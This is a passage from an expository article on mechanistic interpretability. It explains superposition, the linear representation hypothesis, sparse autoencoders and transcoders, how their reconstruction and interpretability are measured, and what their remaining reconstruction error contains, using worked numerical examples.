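# What sparse autoencoders, cross-layer transcoders and nonlinear decoders show of a model's activations

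## What activations are and what a decoder does with them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the individual internal steps by which neural networks produce their outputs. In a language model, researchers study activations, the vast number of vectors (long lists of numbers) that the model computes as it processes text. People can't read these lists directly, so researchers have built decoders, which translate an activation into parts a person can inspect, such as a short list of active concepts or a paragraph of English. The original numbers are then rebuilt from those parts to check the translation. The best-known decoder is the sparse autoencoder. Others include cross-layer transcoders, polynomial and other nonlinear decoders, and natural language autoencoders. A more powerful decoder can rebuild the numbers with less error, but researchers dispute whether it then shows more of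 the model's computation or only describes in finer detail the text the model was processing.

### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every token that might come next.

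Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens in between as a running sum. Each token position has a residual stream, a vector that starts out as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. After layer i the stream is

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(i) is the output of its MLP, or multilayer perceptron. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

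Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head takes information from the streams of some tokens and writes it into the stream of another. For example, to choose correctly between "does" and "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", a model needs the information that "athlete" is singular. Only attention can move that information from "athlete" to the end of the phrase.

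The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. The numbers in the longer list are the MLP's neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. For decoders, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, usually taken from the residual stream but sometimes from inside the MLP or from its output.

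### Why single neurons are hard to read

There is no reason to expect each number in a residual stream activation to have its own meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and have a model that behaves identically, although every coordinate would hold something different. Individual neurons are more likely to have their own meanings, because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

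Even so, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a label for one would be either false or useless. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one concept is present, the others look slightly present too. If concepts are sparse, so that any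 given text involves only a few of them, the interference seldom builds up, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of what remains.

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were often present together, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a large transformer, demand for the residual stream's dimensions is much greater. By the arithmetic in the 2021 framework paper, the neurons in the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and their output has to pass through it.

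A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common cases, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one case only, the average prediction loss is ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two cases, although the network stores nothing in overlapping directions. A neuron that is hard to label can still be a good unit for tracing what a model does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control how a model with eight billion parameters makes verbs agree with their subjects. They argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they examined the MLP's output instead of the neurons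 inside it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions, and an activation is a sum of those directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* divides the hypothesis into two components: decomposability, meaning that an activation can be described in terms of independently understandable concepts, and linearity, meaning that each concept has a direction. The hypothesis requires only the representation of a concept to be linear, not the computation that produces it. Whether a text is sarcastic, for example, may be a very complicated function of its words.

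In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) write the activation for a text x as f(x) = A·z(x). The list z(x) holds one number for each concept, none of them negative and at most K of them above zero. The columns of the matrix A are the concepts' directions, and A has far more columns than rows. In their example, a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon needs only a handful of the enormous number of concepts a model might represent: tennis, the two players, a championship match, an event in England, a decisive win. They add a condition on A which ensures that two different lists, each with at most K positive numbers, never produce the same activation, so the activation determines which concepts are present.

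We know less about how much of this is true of real models than the idea's popularity suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, that some do. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction captures a day's place in the cycle. Others place numbers along a spiral. The weak version is consistent with these examples because it claims only that some concepts have linear directions, but for the same reason it predicts little about any concept that nobody has yet examined.

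Results also depend on which concept the researcher looks for. The survey describes researchers who tried to read the colour of each piece from the activations of a small model trained on the board game Othello, using a linear formula. The formula was correct only 62–75% of the time when they labelled the pieces black and white, but 99% of the time when they labelled them "mine" and "yours". A failure to find a direction may therefore only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong concept.

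### Encoder, code and decoder

A decoding tool has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂. (Strictly, "decoder" means only this second half, but the word is also used for the whole tool.) In a sparse autoencoder, the code is a long list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero. The decoder computes x̂ as a weighted sum, multiplying each latent's fixed direction by the latent's value and adding the results. Other tools use a piece of text as the code, or a decoder that is not a weighted sum. The reconstruction error is x − x̂, usually measured by its squared length. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its error is the true output minus the predicted output, measured the same way.

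A case small enough to work by hand shows what can go right and wrong. Let activations have just two numbers, and let three directions of length 1 lie 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.866), d3 = (−0.5, −0.866).

The three directions might stand for tennis, a question, and French text. These concepts share two dimensions in a triangle, one of the arrangements that the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learned. A text that is strongly about tennis and somewhat like a question might produce the activation 2·d1 + 1·d2 = (1.5, 0.866), whose squared length is 3. The table lists several codes for this activation.

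| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 on d1, 1 on d2 | (1.5, 0.866) | 0 |
| 1.5 on d1 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| 3 on d1, 2 on d2, 1 on d3 | (1.5, 0.866) | 0 |
| 1 on d1, −1 on d3 | (1.5, 0.866) | 0 |

Two latents reconstruct the activation exactly. With d1 alone, the best fit leaves an error of 0.75 out of 3, and the description omits the question. The codes in the last two rows also have no error, but both describe the text incorrectly. They reconstruct the activation exactly because the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every latent doesn't change the reconstruction. Sparsity rules out the code with three latents, and the ban on negative values rules out the other. Without those two assumptions, we couldn't tell from a perfect reconstruction whether the text contained any French.

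The encoder's task is harder than the decoder's. The simplest way to measure how much of a direction an activation contains is the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. For this activation, the dot products with d1, d2 and d3 are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, although the true values are 2, 1 and 0. The dot product with d2 is 0 because the tennis component, 2·d1, contributes 2 × (−0.5) = −1, which cancels the 1 from d2 itself. Many encoders then set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. Here that leaves only 1.5 on d1, which is the one-latent fit from the table, with an error of 0.75. If the text had been about tennis only, with activation 2·d1, the dot products would have been 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU would have produced the correct values, 2, 0 and 0.

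So a model can store concepts linearly without making them easy to read linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions are needed when at most k of m concepts are present at once. If any recovery method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough. If a single dot product has to recover each concept to within a small error, the number needed grows almost as fast as k². In that case, k²·log m is enough, and the minimum is about (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Under either requirement, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but far fewer can be present at once if dot products have to recover them. Adding a ReLU to the dot product does not help much.

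### Three things that "seeing more" can mean

When researchers report that one decoder reveals more than another, they may mean that it reconstructs more of the activation, identifies more of the concepts in it, or lets them follow more of the computation. The three-direction example is enough to show how these differ.

A better reconstruction leaves less error, as when the squared error falls from 0.75 to 0. Researchers often report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. This measure is easy to compute, but an autoencoder can score well on it by merging separate concepts. Suppose we add a fourth direction, d4 = (0.866, 0.5), which points the same way as the activation. One latent with the value 1.732 now rebuilds the activation exactly, with a shorter code than before, but it merges "tennis" and "question" into a single unit.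 *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which an autoencoder with infinitely many latents, only one of them active at a time, could rebuild every activation perfectly and have no structure at all. The paper states that better reconstruction and sparsity are not the ultimate objective.

A code names more when it lets a person say what is in the activation. The one-latent code in the table correctly identifies tennis despite its error, while the code that uses d4 has no error but gives only "a question about tennis". The numbers don't determine whether that counts as one concept or two, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in the toy-model paper that they have no satisfactory definition. The literature also uses "feature" for both a property of the text and the latent that is supposed to track it. Peng, Movva and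 colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Position*, and argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts a researcher could not have listed beforehand, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people will click on it. For that purpose, it matters little whether the language model itself ever uses the concept.

An activation's code can differ from what the next layer receives, which matters to anyone who wants to follow the computation. Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes the dot product of the activation with d1. Its input is 1.5, made up of 2 from tennis and −0.5 from the overlap with the question. The code "2 on d1, 1 on d2" correctly describes what went into the activation, but an explanation that gives the neuron an input of 2 describes a different network. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder over stronger search methods for a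 similar reason. They feared the stronger methods might be "too strong" and recover concepts that the model has no means of extracting from the activation.

Families of decoder differ in how much they prioritize rebuilding the activation or naming what it contains. Sparse autoencoders are designed to do both, through a small number of latents that each ideally stand for one concept. Nonlinear decoders that keep a list of latents are designed first to rebuild, by capturing the part of the activation that a weighted sum misses. Natural language autoencoders are designed to name the contents most literally, in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description.

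Cross-layer transcoders are meant to capture a model's computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) chose transcoders over sparse autoencoders because a transcoder's latents replace the MLP's nonlinear step, so they could calculate how much each latent contributes to later ones on a given prompt. They also warn that the replacement may reach the same outputs by different mechanisms. Every decoder has some form of this problem. All four families learn mainly by reducing reconstruction error, which a training run can compute at every step without anyone judging whether a name fits or whether a mechanism is the model's own.

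## How reconstruction and interpretability are measured

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² means little by itself, because activations have much larger norms in some layers and models than in others. An error of 0.75 is large if activations have a squared norm of 3, but negligible if they have a squared norm of 3,000.

Researchers therefore compare a decoder with a trivial guess, which is to answer with the average activation x̄ every time. The fraction of variance explained is

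FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²).

A perfect decoder scores 1, one only as good as the trivial guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The ratio on the right is the fraction unexplained, also called normalized squared error. Gao and colleagues report this ratio instead of FVE.

The FVE depends on the choice of texts as well as on the decoder. With the three directions for tennis, a question and French text, six texts cover every way of having one concept at strength 2 and another at strength 1. Their activations average to zero and each has a squared length of 3, so guessing the average leaves an error of 3 on each text. The best code with one latent leaves an error of 0.75, so the unexplained share is 0.75/3, or 25%, and the FVE is 0.75. If we keep only the two texts that are mainly about tennis, 2·d1 + 1·d2 and 2·d1 + 1·d3, their average is (1.5, 0), which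 is also what the one-latent code reconstructs for both. The code and its error on these texts are unchanged, but guessing the average now gives the same error, so the unexplained share is 100% and the FVE is 0.

### Sparsity and loss recovered

A decoder can reach a higher FVE by using more latents for each activation, so researchers also report L0, the average number of latents above zero per activation. Principal component analysis, for example, can rebuild activations perfectly, but it needs about as many active components as the activation has dimensions. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger total number of latents also makes it easier to reach a lower error, even with the same number active. A fair comparison therefore holds both L0 and the total number of latents fixed, though neither number measures whether the latents mean anything.

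To find out whether a reconstruction keeps what the model needs, researchers run the model with reconstructions in place of the activations at one layer. They then measure its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the usual score as

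loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with reconstructions, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2, 2.5 and 12, the reconstructions recover 95% of the loss.

This score can make even a poor reconstruction look good, because H₀ is measured with the residual stream set to zero, which wrecks the model's predictions. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million latents and scored 98.2%. The same result looks much worse when measured in compute. They estimated that training a language model to the loss GPT-4 has when running on the reconstructions would take only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

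Autoencoders with the same squared error can damage a model's predictions by different amounts. The TopK autoencoders that Gao and colleagues favour keep only the k largest latents and set the rest to zero. They damaged predictions less than earlier designs with the same sparsity and squared error.

### What squared error gives priority to

Two reconstructions can have the same squared error and still preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) attributes this to how training allocates a limited code. A sparse code has to leave something out, and squared error penalizes each omission by how far it displaces the reconstruction. Omitting a concept that moves activations only slightly therefore adds little error, even if a simple formula could reliably recover that concept from the original activations.

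Deshpande's alternative is to check what such formulas can still read. For a given target, such as whether each text is a question, one fits the best linear readout (a weighted sum of coordinates) to the original activations, fits another to the reconstructions, and compares their predictions. The "decoder" in the paper's title is this readout, not the half of an autoencoder that rebuilds activations. If the rows of a matrix X are n activations and y lists the target's value for each, the fitted predictions are K_X·y, with

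K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ,

where λ sets a penalty that keeps the readout's weights small. The distortion for that target is ‖K_X·y − K_X̂·y‖².

The smallest case has two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A changes (1, 0) to (1.5, 0) and reproduces (0, 1) exactly. Reconstruction B reproduces (1, 0) exactly and changes (0, 1) to (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per activation, but A distorts a readout of the first coordinate, while B distorts a readout of the second.

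Squared error also gives large displacements more weight than readout distortion does. Let σ² be the sum of the activations' squared displacements along some direction. Omitting that direction adds σ² to the squared error, but it adds only (σ²/(σ² + nλ))² to the readout distortion, an amount that never exceeds 1. With nλ = 1, omitting a direction with σ² = 100 adds 25 times as much squared error as omitting one with σ² = 4, but only about 1.5 times as much readout distortion (0.98 versus 0.64). The larger direction still ranks first under both criteria, so both would keep the same directions if the only limit were the number of directions. The choices can differ when the code is sparse or when the researcher gives extra weight to particular targets.

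Deshpande trained autoencoders on a mixture of the two criteria. On synthetic data, giving extra weight to a group of weakly represented concepts cut the median distortion of their readouts by 25.3% without measurably worsening reconstruction. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a mixture that weighted all targets equally cut distortion by 10.6–11.4% in three pairs of runs. Normalized squared error also fell, by 0.06–0.31%. About two-thirds of randomly chosen targets clearly improved, and about a tenth clearly worsened.

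These gains did not carry over to every use of the reconstructions. When Deshpande put them back into GPT-2, its predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the originals than with a standard autoencoder, but its accuracy fell by 0.9–2.4 percentage points on a task that involves choosing which of two names completes a sentence. In a single comparison on another small model, Pythia-160M, readouts limited to five latents did slightly worse than with a standard autoencoder. If a reconstruction rotates all the activations, a newly fitted readout can adapt but the language model's later layers cannot, so Deshpande kept squared error in the mixture. The evidence comes from one layer of one small model, but the two-activation case proves that a low error doesn't determine which information has survived.

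### Scoring explanations with a language model

Unlike the measures above, auto-interpretability scores depend on interpreting the code, which a language model does. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original version, called simulation, for neurons. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of a neuron based on excerpts of text labelled with the neuron's activation on each token. Given only that explanation, GPT-4 then predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. OpenAI applied the method to 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly.

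Simulation gives overly broad explanations high scores. A good explanation needs both high recall, so that it covers most of the text on which a unit is active, and high precision, so that it excludes text on which the unit is inactive. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has perfect recall but poor precision, because it includes "stop" in every other context. A narrower explanation, "stop after don't", has perfect precision but misses the cases after "won't". Researchers usually run simulation on the excerpts where a unit is most active plus a few random ones. These excerpts rarely contain "stop" in other contexts, so the broad explanation scores well. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as autoencoders grow and their latents become more specific.

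Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat an explanation as a yes-or-no test instead. They run an autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text and show a language model 40 short excerpts on which a latent is active, with the active tokens highlighted. They then test the resulting explanation on 100 excerpts where the latent is active, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 100 where it is inactive. They score the explanation in two main ways:

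- In detection, the scoring model reads whole excerpts and judges which ones activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, every excerpt has some tokens marked, and the scoring model judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activated the latent.

An explanation that gives the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so it helps to run both. Scoring 100,000 latents with an open model costs about $600–700 with fuzzing or detection and at least $3,600 with simulation. People also rated 81 explanations, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

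High scores are still weak evidence about what a latent does. All three methods test whether an explanation predicts when a latent is active, not how the latent affects the model. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes a model write words about reputation, but its explanation had a detection score of only 0.6 because the texts that activate it have no simple description. A high score can also overstate how well an explanation predicts activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an audit of the GPT-2 explanations, found that even the top-scoring 0.6% were far from faithful to the neurons' behaviour. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that latents from networks with random weights can score about as well as latents from trained ones.

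### Sparse probing and SAEBench

Sparse probing looks for latents that track a given concept, whereas auto-interpretability looks for a concept that describes a given latent. The researcher takes labelled texts, such as biographies labelled by profession, and averages each latent's value within each text. The researcher then picks the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on those alone. High accuracy means that a single latent tracks the concept if k = 1, but the concept may be spread over several latents if k = 5. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 72% accuracy with one latent and 85% with five on a widely used autoencoder for Google's model Gemma-2-2B. The method covers only concepts that somebody has already labelled.

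SAEBench combines sparse probing with seven other measures.

| Measure | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Put reconstructions into the model and measure its prediction loss |
| Auto-interpretability | Judge from an explanation which excerpts activate a latent |
| Sparse probing | Predict a labelled concept from one, two or five latents |
| Feature absorption | Look for arbitrary gaps, such as a "starts with S" latent that skips some words starting with S |
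| RAVEL | Edit latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and check that others stay the same |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents linked to biology and check that the model loses only that knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Delete latents for gender and check whether a biased classifier of professions improves |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Delete latents for one category and check that only that category's classifier gets worse |

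Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, and their rankings by reconstruction often differed from their rankings by the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts at several levels, reconstructed less well than TopK autoencoders but came first on five of the eight measures. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved both loss recovered and auto-interpretability. But it also worsened feature absorption, which means some concepts were separated less cleanly. This happened in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders.

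Auto-interpretability scores also need a baseline. SAEBench's test uses 14 excerpts per latent, ten of them chosen at random. If none of those ten activates the latent, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right 71% of the time. The Gemma autoencoder's 84% is less impressive against that baseline than it would be against 50%.

Chanin audited six of the suite's interpretability measures by repeating them with new random seeds, following them through training, and applying some to synthetic data with known concepts. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect one built from the true concepts. With 500 latents deleted, scores on this measure and on targeted probe perturbation both fell during training, as if training made autoencoders worse. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable. But probing with 16 latents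 reached over 99% accuracy for nearly every autoencoder trained on the synthetic data, even though their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. No interpretability measure separated autoencoders as clearly and steadily as squared error, so researchers who want to detect a small improvement have a practical reason to rely on it.

### Comparing different families of decoder

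Researchers designed most of these measures for sparse autoencoders. In other families, a score with the same name can stand for a different quantity.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.6–0.8 for their natural language autoencoders, after scaling every activation to length 1. With scaling, the decoder doesn't have to predict an activation's length, and a few extreme activations can't dominate the score. Suppose 99 activations have length 1 and one has length 100. A decoder that rebuilt only the long one would explain nearly all the variance without scaling, but only about 1% with it. The team did find rare activations in the model Gemma-3-27B that were much longer than the rest. Gao and colleagues also scale activations to length 1, but an FVE from a study that doesn't is not comparable with either team's. A written description has no L0, so it is not obvious how to compare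 a paragraph of up to about 500 tokens with 32 active latents.

Bilinear autoencoders reconstruct the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of coordinates in the activation x, instead of x itself (*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, 2026). For the activation (1.5, 0.866), the matrix entries are 2.25, 1.299, 1.299 and 0.75, and their squares add up to 9. The one-latent reconstruction (1.5, 0) gives a matrix with 2.25 in one corner and zeros elsewhere. Its squared error is 3.94, or 44% of the total, while the same reconstruction misses only 25% of the vector's squared length. The matrix is the same for x and −x, so even a perfect score leaves the activation's sign undetermined.

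A transcoder's error partly reflects the difficulty of predicting an MLP's output from its input. A sparse autoencoder trained on the MLP's output only has to encode a vector it is given sparsely, whereas a transcoder has to approximate the MLP's whole calculation, which *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes as the harder optimization problem. A transcoder may therefore have captured more of the computation than a sparse autoencoder despite having a higher error. Sparse probing can also put transcoders at a disadvantage, because scores are higher when latents keep whatever information the activation held, while a transcoder's latents only need to represent what the MLP uses.

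Prediction loss makes the tools easier to compare. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) measures how much the model's loss rises when the output of a transcoder or sparse autoencoder replaces the original activations. Skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output, raised the loss less than sparse autoencoders did in every model tested, and their latents had higher auto-interpretability scores. Such a comparison is fair only if both tools replace the same vector. Replacing one MLP's output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, whereas an error in reconstructing the stream itself affects everything that later layers receive at that position.

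## Sparse autoencoders and what their reconstruction error contains

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with a single hidden layer. Researchers record many activations from a trained language model and train the autoencoder to rebuild each one from a small number of latents. The language model doesn't change.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation with n numbers and z a code with m latents, where m is much larger than n. The encoder and decoder compute

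z = σ(W_enc·(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

The encoder subtracts a fixed vector, b_dec, from the activation. It then takes one weighted sum of the result for each latent, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function σ, which is ReLU in the simplest design. The decoder forms the usual weighted sum and puts b_dec back. The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions, and the full set of them is the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimize

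‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖z‖₁.

The second term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by λ. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but that number stays the same when a latent's value changes slightly, so it can't guide training, which works by small adjustments. They penalize the sum instead because it falls as a latent shrinks towards zero. However, a network could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent and doubling the length of every direction. Holding each direction's length at 1 prevents this.

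The L1 penalty also makes the latents too small. The earlier activation (1.5, 0.866) consists of 2 on tennis and 1 on question. If the dictionary already contains the right three directions and λ = 0.2, the correct code has no error and a penalty of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. A code with 1.8 on tennis and 0.8 on question has a squared error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.52. Its total of 0.56 is the lowest possible, so training favors this code, in which the right latents are active but their values are too low.

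TopK autoencoders limit the number of active latents directly and drop the penalty, so nothing pushes down the values of the active latents. But a simple activation gets as many latents as a complicated one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists three other common designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any value below it to zero. Gated autoencoders use a separate pathway to determine which latents are active.

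Dictionaries usually have many times more latents than the activations have dimensions. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on every layer of two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, each dictionary has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the average activation uses about 80 or 160 of them. Doubling the number of active latents hardly changed the FVE, although it generally brought the model's predictions closer to its normal ones. Gao and colleagues trained a much larger dictionary on GPT-4, with 16 million latents.

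### What the decoder assumes

The designs differ in their encoders and penalties but use the same type of decoder. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis that, apart from b_dec, an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions. A latent's value can vary from text to text, but its direction stays the same whatever other latents are active.

Suppose questions about tennis shift the activation in a way that neither tennis nor questions do alone. The decoder can't adjust the tennis direction when a question is present, so the autoencoder needs another latent for the combination. A thousand concepts have almost 500,000 possible pairs, so it wouldn't have enough latents to do this often. Concepts that lie along curves, such as the days of the week, cause a similar problem.

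The encoder adds its own assumptions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each design is biased towards concepts arranged in the way its encoder assumes, and misses others. An autoencoder can also fail when the decoder's assumption is true. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) considers only concepts that have fixed directions, and finds that autoencoders still learn wrong directions if the concepts are correlated and researchers set the number of active latents incorrectly.

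### Splitting the error

Gao and colleagues found that the error falls as autoencoders get wider, but levels off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated what the remaining error contains. They used 329 public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of text, fitted linear formulas to 150,000 of them, and tested the formulas on the rest. One formula predicts the squared length of the error from the activation x, and another predicts the whole error vector as B·x, where B is a matrix.

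According to the paper's summary, a linear formula predicts over 90% of the variation in the error's norm and about half of the error vector. Results ranged from 70% to 95% for the norm and from 15% to 72% for the vector, depending on the model, the layer and the autoencoder. The vector was harder to predict for wider autoencoders and for those with more active latents.

An autoencoder that lacks latents for some concepts would produce this pattern. Suppose a missing concept's direction is perpendicular to every direction the autoencoder has learned. The error then contains the concept's whole contribution to the activation, and a matrix that projects activations onto the missing direction recovers that contribution exactly. The error's squared norm is also predictable if each missing concept has a fixed strength whenever it is present. For example, suppose two such concepts have perpendicular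 unit directions y₁ and y₂ and strengths 2 and 3. The squared norm is 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. The dot product of the activation with 2·y₁ + 3·y₂ gives the same three numbers.

The autoencoder's own mistakes are harder to predict. For example, if it sets weak latents to zero, the error grows with a concept's strength up to some threshold and then disappears, which no linear formula can reproduce.

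B does more than correct for reconstructions that are too short. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if B corrected only for that, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

They then looked at how the error changes with width. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they took autoencoders with about 60 active latents and fitted the unexplained share of the variance, U, as a function of the number of latents, m:

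U(m) = c + a·m^(−p).

The part of U that remained after adding the linear prediction B·x to the reconstruction was nearly the same at every width, so they fitted it with a horizontal line, N. The fit divides the error into three parts:

- a·m^(−p) comes from absent features, which a wider autoencoder would learn.
- c − N is linear error, which the activation predicts but extra width doesn't remove.
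- N is nonlinear error, which neither the reconstruction nor a linear formula captures.

The floor, c, lies above N, so if the trend continues, even an extremely wide autoencoder would leave some linear error as well as all of the nonlinear error. This prediction is very uncertain because the floor is extrapolated from a handful of autoencoders at one layer. The nonlinear share was also flat at a middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter model, but at other layers it fell somewhat with width. The nonlinear share also falls when more latents are active, so the floor applies only to a given level of sparsity.

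Autoencoders of every size reconstruct the same tokens poorly. Multiplying a small autoencoder's error on each token by a constant predicts much of a large autoencoder's error on that token. In plots of individual tokens, the linear part of the error shrank as the autoencoders got wider, while the nonlinear part stayed mostly the same.

### Whether the parts really differ

A regression can split any vector into a part it predicts and a part it doesn't, so the split needs independent support. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error from one Gemma autoencoder, which they chose because the two parts were about the same size. The new autoencoders left 54% of the variance unexplained on the linear part and 59% on the nonlinear part. Latents learned from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on auto-interpretability. Neither difference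 is large, but both fit the idea that the linear part contains more concepts that the original autoencoder didn't learn.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) offers further support. It applies the same split to the error of autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B that specialize in clinical text. These left less error than general-purpose autoencoders, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. We would expect this if a narrower range of text lets a dictionary cover more of the concepts it would otherwise miss.

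The nonlinear part of the error still affects the language model's predictions. Engels and colleagues added the parts of the error back to the reconstruction one at a time and ran Gemma on the result. Each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. A decoder that recovered only the missing concepts would therefore leave much of the damage to the predictions unrepaired.

It is less certain what the nonlinear part consists of. The paper hypothesizes that much of it comes from the autoencoder giving its learned latents slightly wrong values or directions. To check whether the regressions could detect such mistakes, the team treated an autoencoder's reconstructions as if they were real activations, so that every concept in them was known. They then removed some latents and added random noise to the activations, to represent dense structure that no sparse code could describe,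 and to the reconstructions, to represent the autoencoder's own mistakes. The estimates of each kind of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90.

However, the method failed on a simpler test. When the team built artificial activations from random directions, the line that should have been flat was bent even without noise. They suspect that random directions lack structure that real latents have. Even so, interpreting the flat line requires assuming that real activations resemble sums of the latents that autoencoders have already found.

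Engels and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. The first keeps the dictionary and replaces the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that builds a code for each activation step by step. With the same number of active latents, it reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

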